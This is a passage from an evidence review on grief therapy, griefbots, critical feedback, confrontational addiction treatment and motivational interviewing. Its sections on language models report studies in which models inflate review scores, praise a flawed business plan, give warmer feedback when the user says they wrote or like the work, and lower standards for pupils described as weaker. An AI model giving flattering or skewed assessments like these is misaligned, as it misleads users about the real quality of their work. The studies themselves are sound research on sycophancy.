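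Behavioural activation, a less painful treatment that helps people resume rewarding activities, may also work. Bryant and colleagues describe an online trial in which both exposure and behavioural activation reduced grief more than a waiting list did. Rosner, Rimane and colleagues (2018), in *Treating prolonged grief disorder with prolonged grief-specific cognitive behavioral therapy*, mention a small trial suggesting that behavioural activation might be enough. According to de Lang, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Treating prolonged grief disorder with CBT for insomnia*, the best current treatments help only about half of patients and can be emotionally taxing. They plan to test whether treating patients' insomnia relieves their grief.

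*Care of Bereaved Persons* (Ahluwalia, Bandini and Maglione, 2026) reviewed 169 trials and found moderately strong evidence that individual psychotherapy improves grief in bereaved people generally. The evidence for self-help and writing was conflicting, negative or too limited to judge. A psychiatrist commenting on the review objected that it groups normal grief with the disorder, and asked why anyone should treat normal grief at all. Debriefing after trauma illustrates why that question matters.

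### Debriefing after trauma

In the 1980s and 1990s, survivors of accidents, violence and disasters often received psychological debriefing. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* describes the usual procedure as a single session, alone or in a group, within hours or days of the event. Survivors talked about what had happened and learned what reactions to expect. The session was meant to prevent PTSD by getting them to process the event quickly. Nobody assessed them first, because having been through the event was considered reason enough to debrief them.

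*Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* summarises two reviews covering 13 trials, and neither review found that a single debriefing prevented PTSD. In one review, six of 11 trials found no effect and two found that debriefing made things worse. The trials with the longest follow-up were more likely to find negative effects, which suggests lasting harm rather than temporary distress. Most guidelines now advise against routine single-session debriefing.

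The evidence on debriefing after trauma at work is a little more mixed. In *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis of such cases, four controlled studies found a significant benefit and one found significant harm. Overall, there was no consistent evidence that debriefing helped.

A survivor in a debriefing and a patient in Bryant's trial may both have described the worst night of their lives to a professional, but almost everything else was different.

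| | Exposure in Bryant's trial | Single-session debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Who | People with prolonged grief disorder | Anyone who went through the event |
| When | At least a year after the death, and nearly four years on average | Within hours or days |
| Whose choice | Patients accepted treatment for a problem they already had | Organisers offered it to people who might never develop a problem |
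| How often | Four sessions, with practice at home | Once |
| Follow-up | Weekly sessions with the therapist, then assessments for two years | No further sessions |

Because these differences occur together, the trials can't show which matters most. The first is a strong candidate. As *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* points out, only a small proportion of survivors develop PTSD, and going over the trauma may interfere with the recovery that many would have made anyway. The single session is probably also a problem, since it may be an exposure that stops too soon.

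Timing matters for the widow too. A counsellor who presses her for details a week after the funeral is doing something close to debriefing. If three years have passed and she still can't drive past the hospital, the same questions could be part of good treatment.

### From online courses to chatbots

Online grief programmes that don't use chatbots have had mixed results. *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement* found no benefit for older adults. Grief eased in 63% of the people assigned to the programme and 62% of the comparison group.

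Two small trials of online CBT were more encouraging, and both programmes asked people to confront the loss. *A rapid review of the evidence for online interventions for bereavement support* describes one in which 58 people bereaved by suicide either did ten writing assignments with a professional's guidance or waited. Grief symptoms fell more in the writing group, and the improvement lasted a year. The other trial, summarised in *A Scoping Review of Interventions for Family Bereavement Care*, involved 53 people bereaved during the pandemic. It tested an eight-week course that included exposure and had no therapist, and the course also reduced symptoms. Both trials compared treatment with a waiting list, which tends to make a treatment look more effective than it is.

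Some AI grief tools, often called griefbots or deadbots, imitate the dead. A user gives a language model old messages, memories or voice recordings, and the model replies in the dead person's manner. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for at least a month. Seventeen of them used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so people don't need a specialist company's product to have these conversations.

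Many users found comfort in the chatbots. When one woman told a friend how she felt about her grandfather's death, the friend said she had to move on. A chatbot was available at any hour, and users didn't worry about wearing it out. Another woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to a chatbot imitating her grandmother, it felt as if her grandmother was forgiving her, and she felt better even though she knew it wasn't real.

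Users also worried about becoming dependent. One man was afraid of growing attached to an imitation of his friend and then being hurt again. Li and Lan found that people tended to give the chatbot warm memories, leave out family secrets and correct replies that sounded wrong. Over time, their picture of the dead person became more idealised, and some memories from these conversations began to blur with real ones.

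In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 bereaved people try two versions of a chatbot about someone they had lost, for about 20 minutes each. One version spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about them in the third person. A researcher relayed messages between participants and GPT-4 and checked every reply, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Participants found the first version more vivid, and it could comfort or unsettle them. The second felt more distant, which some found steadying and others cold. Most participants raised the risk of becoming too attached.

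Neither study measured grief symptoms over time, so neither can show whether these chatbots help people recover. Manning and colleagues observed a single session, and ten of their 16 participants had chosen a grandparent, so the study provides little evidence about widows or bereaved parents. Li and Lan left out anyone who had given up on the chatbot within a month, which probably excluded many people who found the experience upsetting or useless.

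### Approaching the loss or avoiding it

The case for these chatbots starts from continuing bonds, the idea that people can stay attached to the dead and still mourn healthily. Wortman and Boerner call the belief that mourners must break this attachment a myth that research doesn't support. Good therapy can also include speaking to the dead, as in the letters in Bryant's trial and the imagined conversations in Shear's treatment. A chatbot could help a mourner say what she never got to say. Sometimes the chatbot brings up the loss. One that imitated a grandmother offered the user a hug, then apologised that it could only hug her "in emptiness", which moved the user deeply.

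The case against chatbots that imitate the dead is that they may help a bereaved person avoid accepting the death. Disbelief about the death and avoidance of reminders are both symptoms of prolonged grief disorder, and a chatbot that answers messages as a woman's husband does little to remind her that he is dead. The order of Shear's treatment matters here because patients spend several sessions revisiting the death before they begin the imagined conversation, with a therapist who can respond to what comes up. If a patient feels guilty, the therapist can ask whether there is anything to forgive, whereas a chatbot that she has corrected until it sounds right may just tell her she is forgiven.

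Both views may be correct, but about different people. These chatbots bring users closer to the person who died without necessarily helping them face the death. For most mourners that is probably fine, because they will recover without exposure and some time away from the loss is part of ordinary grieving. The risk is greater for someone who already spends her days longing for her husband, since each conversation could relieve the longing for an hour and then bring it back. This would resemble the cycle of reassurance-seeking in OCD, but nobody has tested whether it happens.

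There is even less evidence about mourners who talk to a general-purpose chatbot about their loss. *Non-death loss and GenAI* describes these chatbots as rapidly becoming some of the largest providers of mental health support in practice. Yet no randomised trial has tested one as a treatment for grief, or tested a chatbot that imitates the dead.

Such a trial should follow people for at least a year, because the longest debriefing trials were the most likely to find harm. It should measure both how comforted people feel and whether they avoid reminders of the death. It should also report results separately for people with prolonged grief disorder, since a chatbot could comfort most users while making it harder for a few to accept the death.

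## When does critical feedback improve people's work?

Most mourners can recover without revisiting the death, but a novelist can't fix a failing plot until she knows it's failing. Somebody usually has to tell her, and hearing it will probably hurt. Even then, the next draft may be no better, and in a surprisingly large share of studies, feedback made people's work worse.

### Comments on the work and comments on the person

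Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effects from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which puts the typical recipient ahead of about two-thirds of people without feedback. But in more than a third of cases, feedback lowered performance. Kluger and DeNisi concluded that neither chance nor whether the feedback was good or bad news could explain this.

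They suggested that feedback works by directing people's attention to the details of the task, to how hard they are trying, or to their sense of who they are, and that it helps less as attention moves away from the task and towards the self. If an editor tells the novelist that her villain has no reason to burn down the house, she thinks about the villain, but if he tells her that she is no storyteller, she thinks about whether to give up writing. Praise can have the same effect, because being called a "born storyteller" also makes her think about herself. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) quotes an influential 2007 review by Hattie and Timperley, who argued that praise "too often deflects attention from the task".

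This theory is plausible, but Kluger and DeNisi called it preliminary. They tested it by comparing studies that differed in many ways besides where the feedback directed attention, and they admitted the role of the task was still poorly understood.

A larger meta-analysis, *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), pooled 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.48, again with a great deal of variation. The effect depended heavily on how much information the feedback contained, and it was larger for cognitive and physical skills than for motivation and behaviour. Wisniewski and colleagues warn against treating all forms of feedback as the same, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular comment.

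The two explanations are hard to separate because remarks about a person's talent rarely contain much information about the work. Both explanations lead to the same advice for the editor.

### Three replies to one paragraph

The following example is invented. A student hands in this paragraph:

"The council should close the high street to cars. Last July it closed the street for the summer fair, and the shops took more money than on any other weekend that year. This proves that cars keep customers away."

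The problem with her example is that the fair would have drawn a crowd whether or not there were cars. Suppose her teacher writes, "Great paragraph! Your example really brings the argument to life." She is pleased and leaves the paragraph as it is.

Suppose he writes instead, "This is lazy. You obviously don't understand how evidence works." That is closer to the truth, because something is wrong with her evidence. But she still doesn't know what, so she might add two more statistics about the fair.

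Or he could tell her what is wrong and where to start: "The fair probably brought the crowds, so you can't tell from the takings what effect closing the street had. Can you find a weekend when the street was closed and nothing else was on?"

The evidence favours this last reply because it contains the most information and keeps her attention on the high street. This is an inference from general patterns, since neither meta-analysis compared these replies.

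Bluntness doesn't make feedback useful. The insult is the harshest of the replies, but it tells the student almost nothing. If the teacher made the useful reply blunter ("Your evidence is worthless, because the fair brought the crowds"), the student could still fix the paragraph, but the harsher wording would sting without teaching her anything more. Bluntness probably has a good reputation because people who soften a criticism often leave out the content as well.

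### High standards and confidence

Precise criticism is useless if the student dismisses it, and sometimes she has reason to be suspicious. In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) studied Black and White undergraduates who received a White reviewer's detailed, largely negative comments on their essays. A Black student in this position may wonder whether the comments reflect her essay or the reviewer's prejudice.

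Some students got only criticism, some got criticism with general praise, and some got what researchers call wise feedback, in which the reviewer explains that the criticism reflects high standards and that the student can meet them. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns et al., 2014) reports that wise feedback made Black students less suspicious of bias and more motivated to revise. Adding general praise worked no better than criticism alone. In follow-up experiments, neither mentioning high standards nor assuring students that they could do better helped on its own.

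These experiments measured what students said about their motivation. To find out what students would do, Yeager and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 44 pupils aged 12 or 13, in the classrooms of three White teachers. The pupils wrote an essay about a personal hero, and the teachers commented on it as they normally would. The researchers then attached one of two notes that the teacher had written by hand earlier. In one, the teacher explained the comments by writing "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". In the other, the teacher wrote only that the comments were there to give the pupil feedback. The teachers didn't know which pupil got which note.

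In the first experiment, pupils could choose whether to revise. Among Black pupils, 64% of those with the wise note revised, compared with 27% of those with the neutral note. Among White pupils, the figures were 82% and 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, the teachers required a revision. Black pupils who received the wise note scored 11.9 out of 15 on the new draft, compared with 9.5 for those who received the neutral note. White pupils scored 12.2 and 11.3, which was again not a significant difference. These scores were adjusted for the quality of the first draft and other factors. Independent markers, who did not know the pupils' race or which note they had received, also gave higher scores to the Black pupils with the wise note. Both Black and White pupils made more of their teachers' suggested corrections if they had received the wise note.

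Yeager and colleagues argue that the note mattered most to Black pupils who distrusted their school. They may be right, but in the main analyses of revision rates and scores, the effect did not differ significantly between Black and White pupils. The comparisons by trust split an already tiny sample into smaller groups.

The note's success also fits slightly poorly with Kluger and DeNisi's account, because the note directs pupils' attention to themselves. Perhaps pupils were already distracted by wondering what the teacher thought of them, and the note answered that question so they could return to the essay. The note contained no information about the essay, and the criticism was no harsher with it than without it. It seems to have made pupils more willing to use the information they already had.

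The note also had to be believable. Yeager and colleagues included only pupils with B and C averages, because failing pupils might find such confidence insincere and those with top marks might see little to improve.

A later test with 94 undergraduates, reported in *Wise feedback and trust in higher education*, did not replicate the benefit. Those students already trusted their instructor and university, so the message may have had no suspicion to remove. But we would also expect this result if the original experiments had overestimated the effect.

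Some claims for wise feedback go much further. The Society for Research in Child Development describes a pilot experiment in which some of 88 pupils received a single show of respect of this kind, in one handwritten sentence. According to the UT Austin College of Liberal Arts, discipline incidents fell the following year and college enrolment rose more than five years later. Those would be extraordinarily large effects for one sentence, and 88 pupils are too few to establish them.

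### Why people keep quiet

People often avoid giving criticism. In a 1970 study by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, volunteers took a phone message asking another participant to call home about some good or bad news. The volunteers were more likely to mention what kind of news it was when it was good. Psychologists call this reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, as in keeping mum.

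Yeager and colleagues cite research finding that teachers also tend to overpraise mediocre work, especially by pupils from racial minorities, to boost the pupils' self-esteem or to show that they themselves aren't prejudiced. Pupils who notice may conclude that the teacher expects little of them.

People may also underestimate how much others want constructive feedback. In *Just Letting You Know*, Nicole Abi-Esber and colleagues (2022) had researchers hand out a survey with food or marker on their faces, and only 4 of 155 people told them about the mark. In five further experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, people underestimated others' desire for feedback, but by less when they imagined being in the other person's place.

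This suggests that the novelist's friends are wrong if they assume she would rather not know. Still, some people may not want criticism, and those who want it in principle may not enjoy it when it comes.

### Can a language model find the flaw?

A chatbot doesn't have to see the novelist socially afterward, so it could in principle criticize her work more frankly than her friends would, but it still has to notice what is wrong with the work.

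*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 165 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clear acceptances 6.8. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as a figure in the abstract that contradicted the results. The models found 12% of the errors, and 22% when instructed to cross-check.

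Some newer models don't inflate their scores. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three models' reviews of 300 ICLR papers with human reviews. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had median scores of 4 for rejected papers and 6 for accepted ones, the same as human reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians were 6 and 8. GPT-5.4 and Claude were harsher than the human reviewers on the best papers, those chosen for talks. None of the three models distinguished these papers from other accepted ones.

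So language models aren't inherently too generous, though excessive generosity may still be common in practice. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), peer reviews written entirely by language models gave higher scores than human reviews to papers at every level of quality, and their scores barely rose as the papers got better. A model can also give a bad paper a realistic score, such as a 4, for the wrong reasons. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that criticisms of missing comparisons with existing methods were more common in the models' reviews, and criticisms of computing costs were more common in the human ones, but they did not check whether each criticism was correct.

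*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) shows how a model can miss the main problem in a business plan. The plan was for a tutoring company in China, where the government banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the plan 9.9 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. When the paper's procedure made the models recall relevant knowledge first, including the ban, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and also identified contradictions in the revenue figures. Gemini still gave the plan 9.9 and praised it for turning the policy into an advantage.

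This is a single example, chosen to make a point. But Claude gave better criticism because it recalled a relevant fact, just as cross-checking improved the reviews in Alharbi's study. An instruction to be harsh might have lowered both scores without anyone learning of the ban.

Language models have done well at criticising code, where it is often easier to check whether a criticism is right. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find bugs, including some that people had inserted deliberately. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. An AI had written the code, so the criticism didn't risk hurting anyone's feelings.

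### When the author is the user

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini gives warmer feedback when the user claims the work. They asked for comments on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without an added remark from the user. GPT-4o then judged which comments were more positive. The table leaves out ties, so 50% would mean the remark made no difference.

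| Remark added by the user | More positive with the remark: standard model | More positive with the remark: model told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The model tended to be warmer towards the author, but these percentages don't show how much warmer. Some of the difference may be ordinary tact, since a considerate editor also chooses her words more carefully when the writer is in the room. The model's reaction to whether the user likes the work is harder to defend, because an author's opinion of a poem doesn't change its quality. This reaction also works against people who lack confidence. If a novelist says she hates her first chapter, the model will probably assess the same chapter more negatively, which looks like criticism but is a way of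 agreeing with her.

Other details about the author can also affect a model's feedback. Alharbi found that models treated papers from prestigious and obscure institutions alike, but *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that they changed their comments on school writing according to how the request described the pupil. "Lower-achieving" pupils got more disapproving comments that concentrated on mechanical errors. Pupils with a learning disability got simplified language and advice to make their writing shorter and easier to follow. This is almost the opposite of wise feedback, because it lowers the standard and implies that the pupil couldn't reach a higher one.

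### What people do with a machine's criticism

On average, AI feedback may be about as useful as human feedback, but the evidence is imprecise. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) pools studies that compared the two. People performed slightly better with AI feedback (g = 0.25, in standard deviations) but perceived human feedback slightly more favourably (g = −0.20). Neither difference is statistically significant, and the plausible range for performance runs from slightly worse with AI feedback to considerably better.

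Telling people that a criticism comes from a machine may not change how much of it they use. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) asked 893 Americans to write notes adding context to political posts. GPT-4 then responded with arguments against the note, arguments supporting it or a neutral restatement, and the participants revised their notes. About half of them believed that a human expert had written the feedback, but this belief made no significant difference to how much of it they appeared to use.

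People seemed to use less of the feedback when it argued against them. Those who did use it were more likely to improve their notes, according to both Democratic and Republican raters. Mohammadi and Yasseri conclude that counterarguments bring the largest improvements if people engage with them.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The paper measured use by how closely the revised note resembled the feedback. Supportive feedback resembles the note from the start, so someone who changed nothing could appear to have used it. The advantage of counterarguments over support was tiny among Democratic raters, though larger among Republican ones. Participants also chose how much to engage, so those who took the counterarguments seriously may have been better at revising.

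Naveed and Fain's study of email writing is a cleaner test of tone. They had 198 people write two emails without help, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Participants then got feedback from GPT-5.4-mini at least twice and revised their drafts. They were randomly assigned to use either the standard model or one of three versions, which were told to put accuracy first, to be gently agreeable, or to agree with and validate the user even at the expense of accuracy.

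People who worked with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their emails, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups, but their final emails were no better. Scores rose by about 0.3 points out of 5 overall, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. All the versions had instructions to give feedback on the draft, so even the flattering ones may have made useful suggestions. The emails were also easy to write, a language model graded them, and some of the improvement may have come from people taking a second look at their drafts. Franker feedback might be more useful on a long report with a buried error.

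In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful than the most flattering one (3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5), even though the accuracy-first version had instructions to be respectful. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it.

A common complaint about AI criticism is that it is vague. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), peer reviewers described comments on their own reviews as generic and easy to ignore. One, who considered his draft finished, resented being told that he hadn't explained enough. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes Writor, a writing tool designed to avoid empty flattery by making its praise specific and combining it with criticism. Writor's feedback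 still scored lower on specificity than on any other quality measured.

Longer comments aren't necessarily more helpful. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) found that language models tended to rate comprehensive feedback higher than the learners it was meant for did. A developer who lets a model choose the best feedback may therefore end up with more than learners can use.

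Some people value frank feedback from a machine. *tAIfa* (2025) describes an AI tool that comments on how teams work together. One user liked that it didn't hold back to spare people's feelings, although another said it wasn't always kind, and its comments were more positive than negative. But frequent criticism can wear people down. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), novice counsellors who got AI feedback on most of their replies felt overwhelmed, and one said, "It feels like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI". A chatbot can list dozens of faults in a chapter within seconds, but a good editor would probably start with the plot and leave punctuation for a later draft.

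## Does confronting people change their behaviour?

Criticism helps a novelist when it tells her something she didn't know about her plot. A man who drinks six beers every Friday already knows how much he drinks, so a counsellor who wants him to cut down can't rely on information alone. One tradition in addiction treatment holds that the counsellor should push him until he admits he has a problem.

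A challenge is any response that questions someone's belief, plan, work or conduct, whatever its tone. Confrontation is a type of challenge that overrides the person's own position by arguing, warning, shaming or giving orders. The counsellor challenges the man when she asks about the sixth beer, but she would be confronting him if she called him an alcoholic who lies to himself and told him to do as she said.

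### The case for confrontation

In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychiatrist Harry Tiebout argued that alcoholics can't see themselves accurately because denial and blame protect their drinking. He thought they recover only when these defences collapse. White and Miller's *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (2007) describes how American counsellors built on this idea. On their view, a sympathetic therapist who leaves denial alone doesn't help, and a wife who phones her husband's boss with an excuse does harm because she spares him the consequences. Counsellors called this "enabling", and they considered comforting an addict a form of collusion.

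The worry about comfort is reasonable, as reassurance in OCD suggests, but it doesn't follow that harsh words will break anyone's denial.

Members of Synanon, a community of recovering addicts founded in California in 1958, attacked and ridiculed each other in a group session called the Game. Some of the first members got clean for the first time in years, and by the mid-1970s more than 500 American programmes had copied the model. Early programmes of this kind sometimes shaved newcomers' heads or made them wear signs saying they were babies. Hazelden, a well-known treatment centre in Minnesota, put patients on a "hot seat" while the others went through a checklist of 23 traits, 22 of which were defects.

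In Synanon, everyone gave and received these attacks, and members supported each other intensely. White and Miller think confrontation became more dangerous when professionals adopted it, because patients couldn't answer back. They think it became more dangerous still when programmes used it on adolescents and people sent by the courts. Hazelden had renounced confrontation by 1985. Yet in a 2001 survey of addiction treatment staff, 46% agreed that "confrontation should be used more".

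### Randomised trials in addiction treatment

White and Miller reviewed four decades of research and found no persuasive evidence that confrontation helps people with addictions. These are some of the randomised trials they describe.

| Trial | Confrontational treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schaefer and others, 1971 | Patients watched films of themselves drunk | 56% dropped out, against 10% of the comparison group, with no benefit for those who stayed |
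| Pomerleau and others, 1978 | Group sessions meant to trigger insight | Four times as many dropouts as in behavioural therapy, and no better results among those who finished |
| Annis and Chan, 1983 | Eight weeks of intensive groups for offenders | No better than the usual regime, and more reoffending among those with low self-esteem |
| Kashner and others, 1992 | A programme that dwelt on older patients' past failures | Less than half the abstinence rate of a supportive programme |
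| Woodall and others, 2000 | Drunk drivers listened to victims and bereaved families | No effect on first offenders, and more reoffending among those with several earlier offences |

The drunk drivers left feeling ashamed, humiliated and guilty, which is what a believer in confrontation would have wanted.

The evidence that confrontation fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it harms. Some of the harm appeared only in subgroups, and many of the trials were small. The two programmes in the 1992 trial probably differed in more than their tone. Miller also has a stake in the question, since he developed the main alternative. Still, if confrontation worked as well as its supporters believed, it is hard to see why so many trials found no benefit.

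A Romanian trial seems to be an exception. Patients watched film of themselves in delirium tremens, the confusion and shaking that can follow alcohol withdrawal, while a doctor explained the symptoms. They relapsed less than patients who didn't watch. White and Miller argue that this wasn't harsh confrontation, because the doctor explained the symptoms gently. The distinction is fair, but it also lets them exclude a result that doesn't fit their argument. A bigger problem is that the researcher who treated the patients also collected the follow-up data and knew who had seen the film.

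Confrontation can also fail because people don't go through with it. In a Johnson intervention, family and friends surprise a drinker with a meeting where they describe what the drinking has done to them and ask him to enter treatment. Early reports of completed meetings were very positive. But when researchers randomly assigned 130 worried relatives and friends to three kinds of help, 70% of those preparing for a Johnson intervention never held the meeting. A second group was referred to Al-Anon, a fellowship for drinkers' families, and a third learned behavioural skills for dealing with the drinker. In the third group, 64% of the drinkers entered treatment, compared with 21% in the other two groups combined.

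### More confrontation, more drinking

The most quoted finding against confrontation comes from *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993). The researchers offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session "checkup". They randomly assigned each person to an immediate checkup in a confrontational style, an immediate checkup in an empathic style, or a delayed checkup. The same counsellors used both styles.

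Drinking fell by 57% overall within six weeks, and the reduction lasted a year. White and Miller report reductions of 69% with the empathic style and 41% with the confrontational one, but the trial was so small that the gap could be due to chance. The randomised comparison therefore doesn't show that confrontation made anyone drink more.

The famous result came from recordings of the sessions. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65). The association is strong, but nobody had assigned the amount of confrontation at random. Counsellors may have argued most with the clients who were least willing to change, and those clients might have kept drinking whatever anyone said.

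Some evidence suggests that the counsellor is at least partly responsible. The confrontational style provoked more resistance in the trial, and resistance predicted worse results. White and Miller also cite an experiment in which counsellors made the same client more or less resistant within a single session by switching styles. This suggests a loop in which a counsellor accuses a client of denial, the client defends himself, and the counsellor takes his defence as proof. However, the experiment did not measure how much people drank afterwards.

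### Encounter groups

In the 1960s and 1970s, many Americans without any disorder joined encounter groups, where strangers spoke bluntly to each other in the hope of personal growth. The psychiatrist Irvin Yalom and two colleagues randomly assigned 210 Stanford students to 18 groups, which met for 30 hours each. Yalom (1995) reports in *Theory & Practice* that six months later, about a third of the students had changed for the better, but 16 (8%) had suffered a psychological injury that still affected them.

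The leader's style seemed to matter a great deal. Smith reports in *What Is the Effect of Being in an Encounter Group?* that 17% of students became casualties under "energisers", who were dominating and demanding, compared with 3% under the gentler "providers". The energisers' students were the most enthusiastic when the groups ended, but a third of them had changed their minds within six months. One energiser, whose group had three casualties, dismissed its members as "too infantile to take responsibility for themselves".

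Smith doubts that the groups did more damage than ordinary student life. The researchers interviewed group members to find casualties, but among students who had not joined a group they counted only those who entered therapy. The rate of entering therapy was 3% among both members and non-members. This is a good objection to the overall casualty rate of 8%, but it weakens the comparison between leaders less, because the researchers used the same procedure for all group members.

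Students were randomly assigned to leaders, so differences between groups are probably partly due to the leaders. However, the leaders' behaviour was not randomised, and a harsh leader may also have been careless or unskilled. Yalom found that groups did best when leaders were very caring, explained a good deal and challenged members a moderate amount. Groups with too little challenge and emotional intensity also did worse, so the study does not support merely keeping everyone comfortable.

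### Scared Straight

Scared Straight programmes use threats more than argument. In the original version, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey shouted at visiting teenagers and told them exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 teenagers stayed out of trouble for the next three months. But there was no comparison group, and three months is a short follow-up.

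A New Jersey trial of the same programme found that 41% of the young people who attended committed new offences within six months, compared with 11% of those who did not. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, point out that the trial was seriously flawed because three of the 11 agencies referring teenagers failed to assign them correctly. They therefore pooled seven trials, including this one, and repeated the analysis without it. Across all seven, attending a programme multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68. If 40 in every 100 teenagers would have offended anyway, about 53 would do so after a visit. When the New Jersey trial was excluded, the odds still rose by a factor of 1.47.

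*Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021), a later meta-analysis, had less negative results. It found almost no effect on delinquency (d = −0.02) but an improvement in attitudes towards it (d = 0.46). It included studies without full randomisation, offences that teenagers reported themselves, and later follow-ups. The randomised trials are better evidence on whether the programmes cause offending, and neither review shows that the programmes prevent it. Both reviews rely on studies from 1967 to 1992, so newer programmes could have different effects.

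How people respond during a confrontation can be a poor guide to how they behave afterwards. In a Californian trial, teenagers who visited a prison scored better on all eight measures of attitude than those who did not. Within a year, however, 81% of the visitors had been arrested, compared with 67% of the others.

Van der Put and colleagues found no clear difference between harsh programmes and mild, educational ones, but they had too few studies to rule one out. Perhaps prison visits are a poor way to prevent crime whether or not the prisoners shout.

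### Motivational interviewing

Miller developed motivational interviewing partly because of an unexpected finding about empathy. He had trained nine counsellors to give problem drinkers the same behavioural therapy, and three supervisors ranked the counsellors by how well they understood clients. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* recounts that this ranking predicted two-thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later. This is also a correlation, and with only nine counsellors it is hard to separate empathy from general competence.

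In motivational interviewing, the counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing. Suppose the man with the six beers says that his wife exaggerates and that he only drinks to relax. The counsellor reflects this back without arguing, saying that the beer helps him switch off and that the complaints feel unfair. He agrees, and because he has nothing to defend, he adds that he does feel rough on Saturdays. She asks what he would like his Saturdays to be, and he says he wants to take his daughter to football.

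"So you want to be the one who takes her," the counsellor says, "and on three of the last four Saturdays you were still in bed."

A client snaps that his counsellor obviously thinks he is an alcoholic. She replies that the label doesn't matter to her and asks what he wants to do about this Saturday. That way she neither insists on the label nor drops the goal he came with to keep him comfortable. NREPP's *Motivational Interviewing*, a summary from an American registry of treatment programmes, describes this method. The counsellor helps the client recognise the gap between his behaviour and his goals, and adjusts her approach when he resists. She also asks permission before giving advice, and they finish with a plan he is willing to commit to.

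This conversation is invented, but it shows how the method can hurt. The remark about Saturdays may hurt more than being called an alcoholic, because he can't dismiss it as someone else's opinion. White and Miller recall counsellors who watched demonstrations and said, "This is actually very confrontational." They suggest keeping confrontation as a goal, in its original sense of coming face to face with something, and dropping the harsh style.

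The measured benefits are modest. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023) covers 93 trials with 22,776 people, most of them in the United States. The table gives the effects on substance use in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour motivational interviewing.

| Compared with | Right after treatment | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
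|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12* |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07* | 0.12 | 0.06* |
| Assessment and feedback | Not measured | 0.09* | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07* | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.03* |

*Not statistically significant.

With an effect of 0.20, the average treated person does better than about 58% of those who got no treatment. That is a useful benefit from a treatment that often takes a single session, but the reviewers have little confidence in most of these numbers, and 69 of the trials had a high risk of bias.

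In the second row, motivational interviewing did little or no better than usual treatment, which included showing people their screening results and advising them to stop. That is awkward for enthusiasts of motivational interviewing. It suggests that a counsellor can tell a drinker directly to cut down without ruining his chances of doing so. It doesn't justify the hot seat, since plain advice is different from humiliation.

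### Antagonistic AI

*Antagonistic AI* (Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, 2024) argues that commercial models are servile because companies train them on how users feel in the moment. It proposes exploring systems that are rude, dismissive or critical, or that interrupt users. Such systems might make people question their assumptions, toughen them against hostility, disrupt bad habits or strengthen their arguments.

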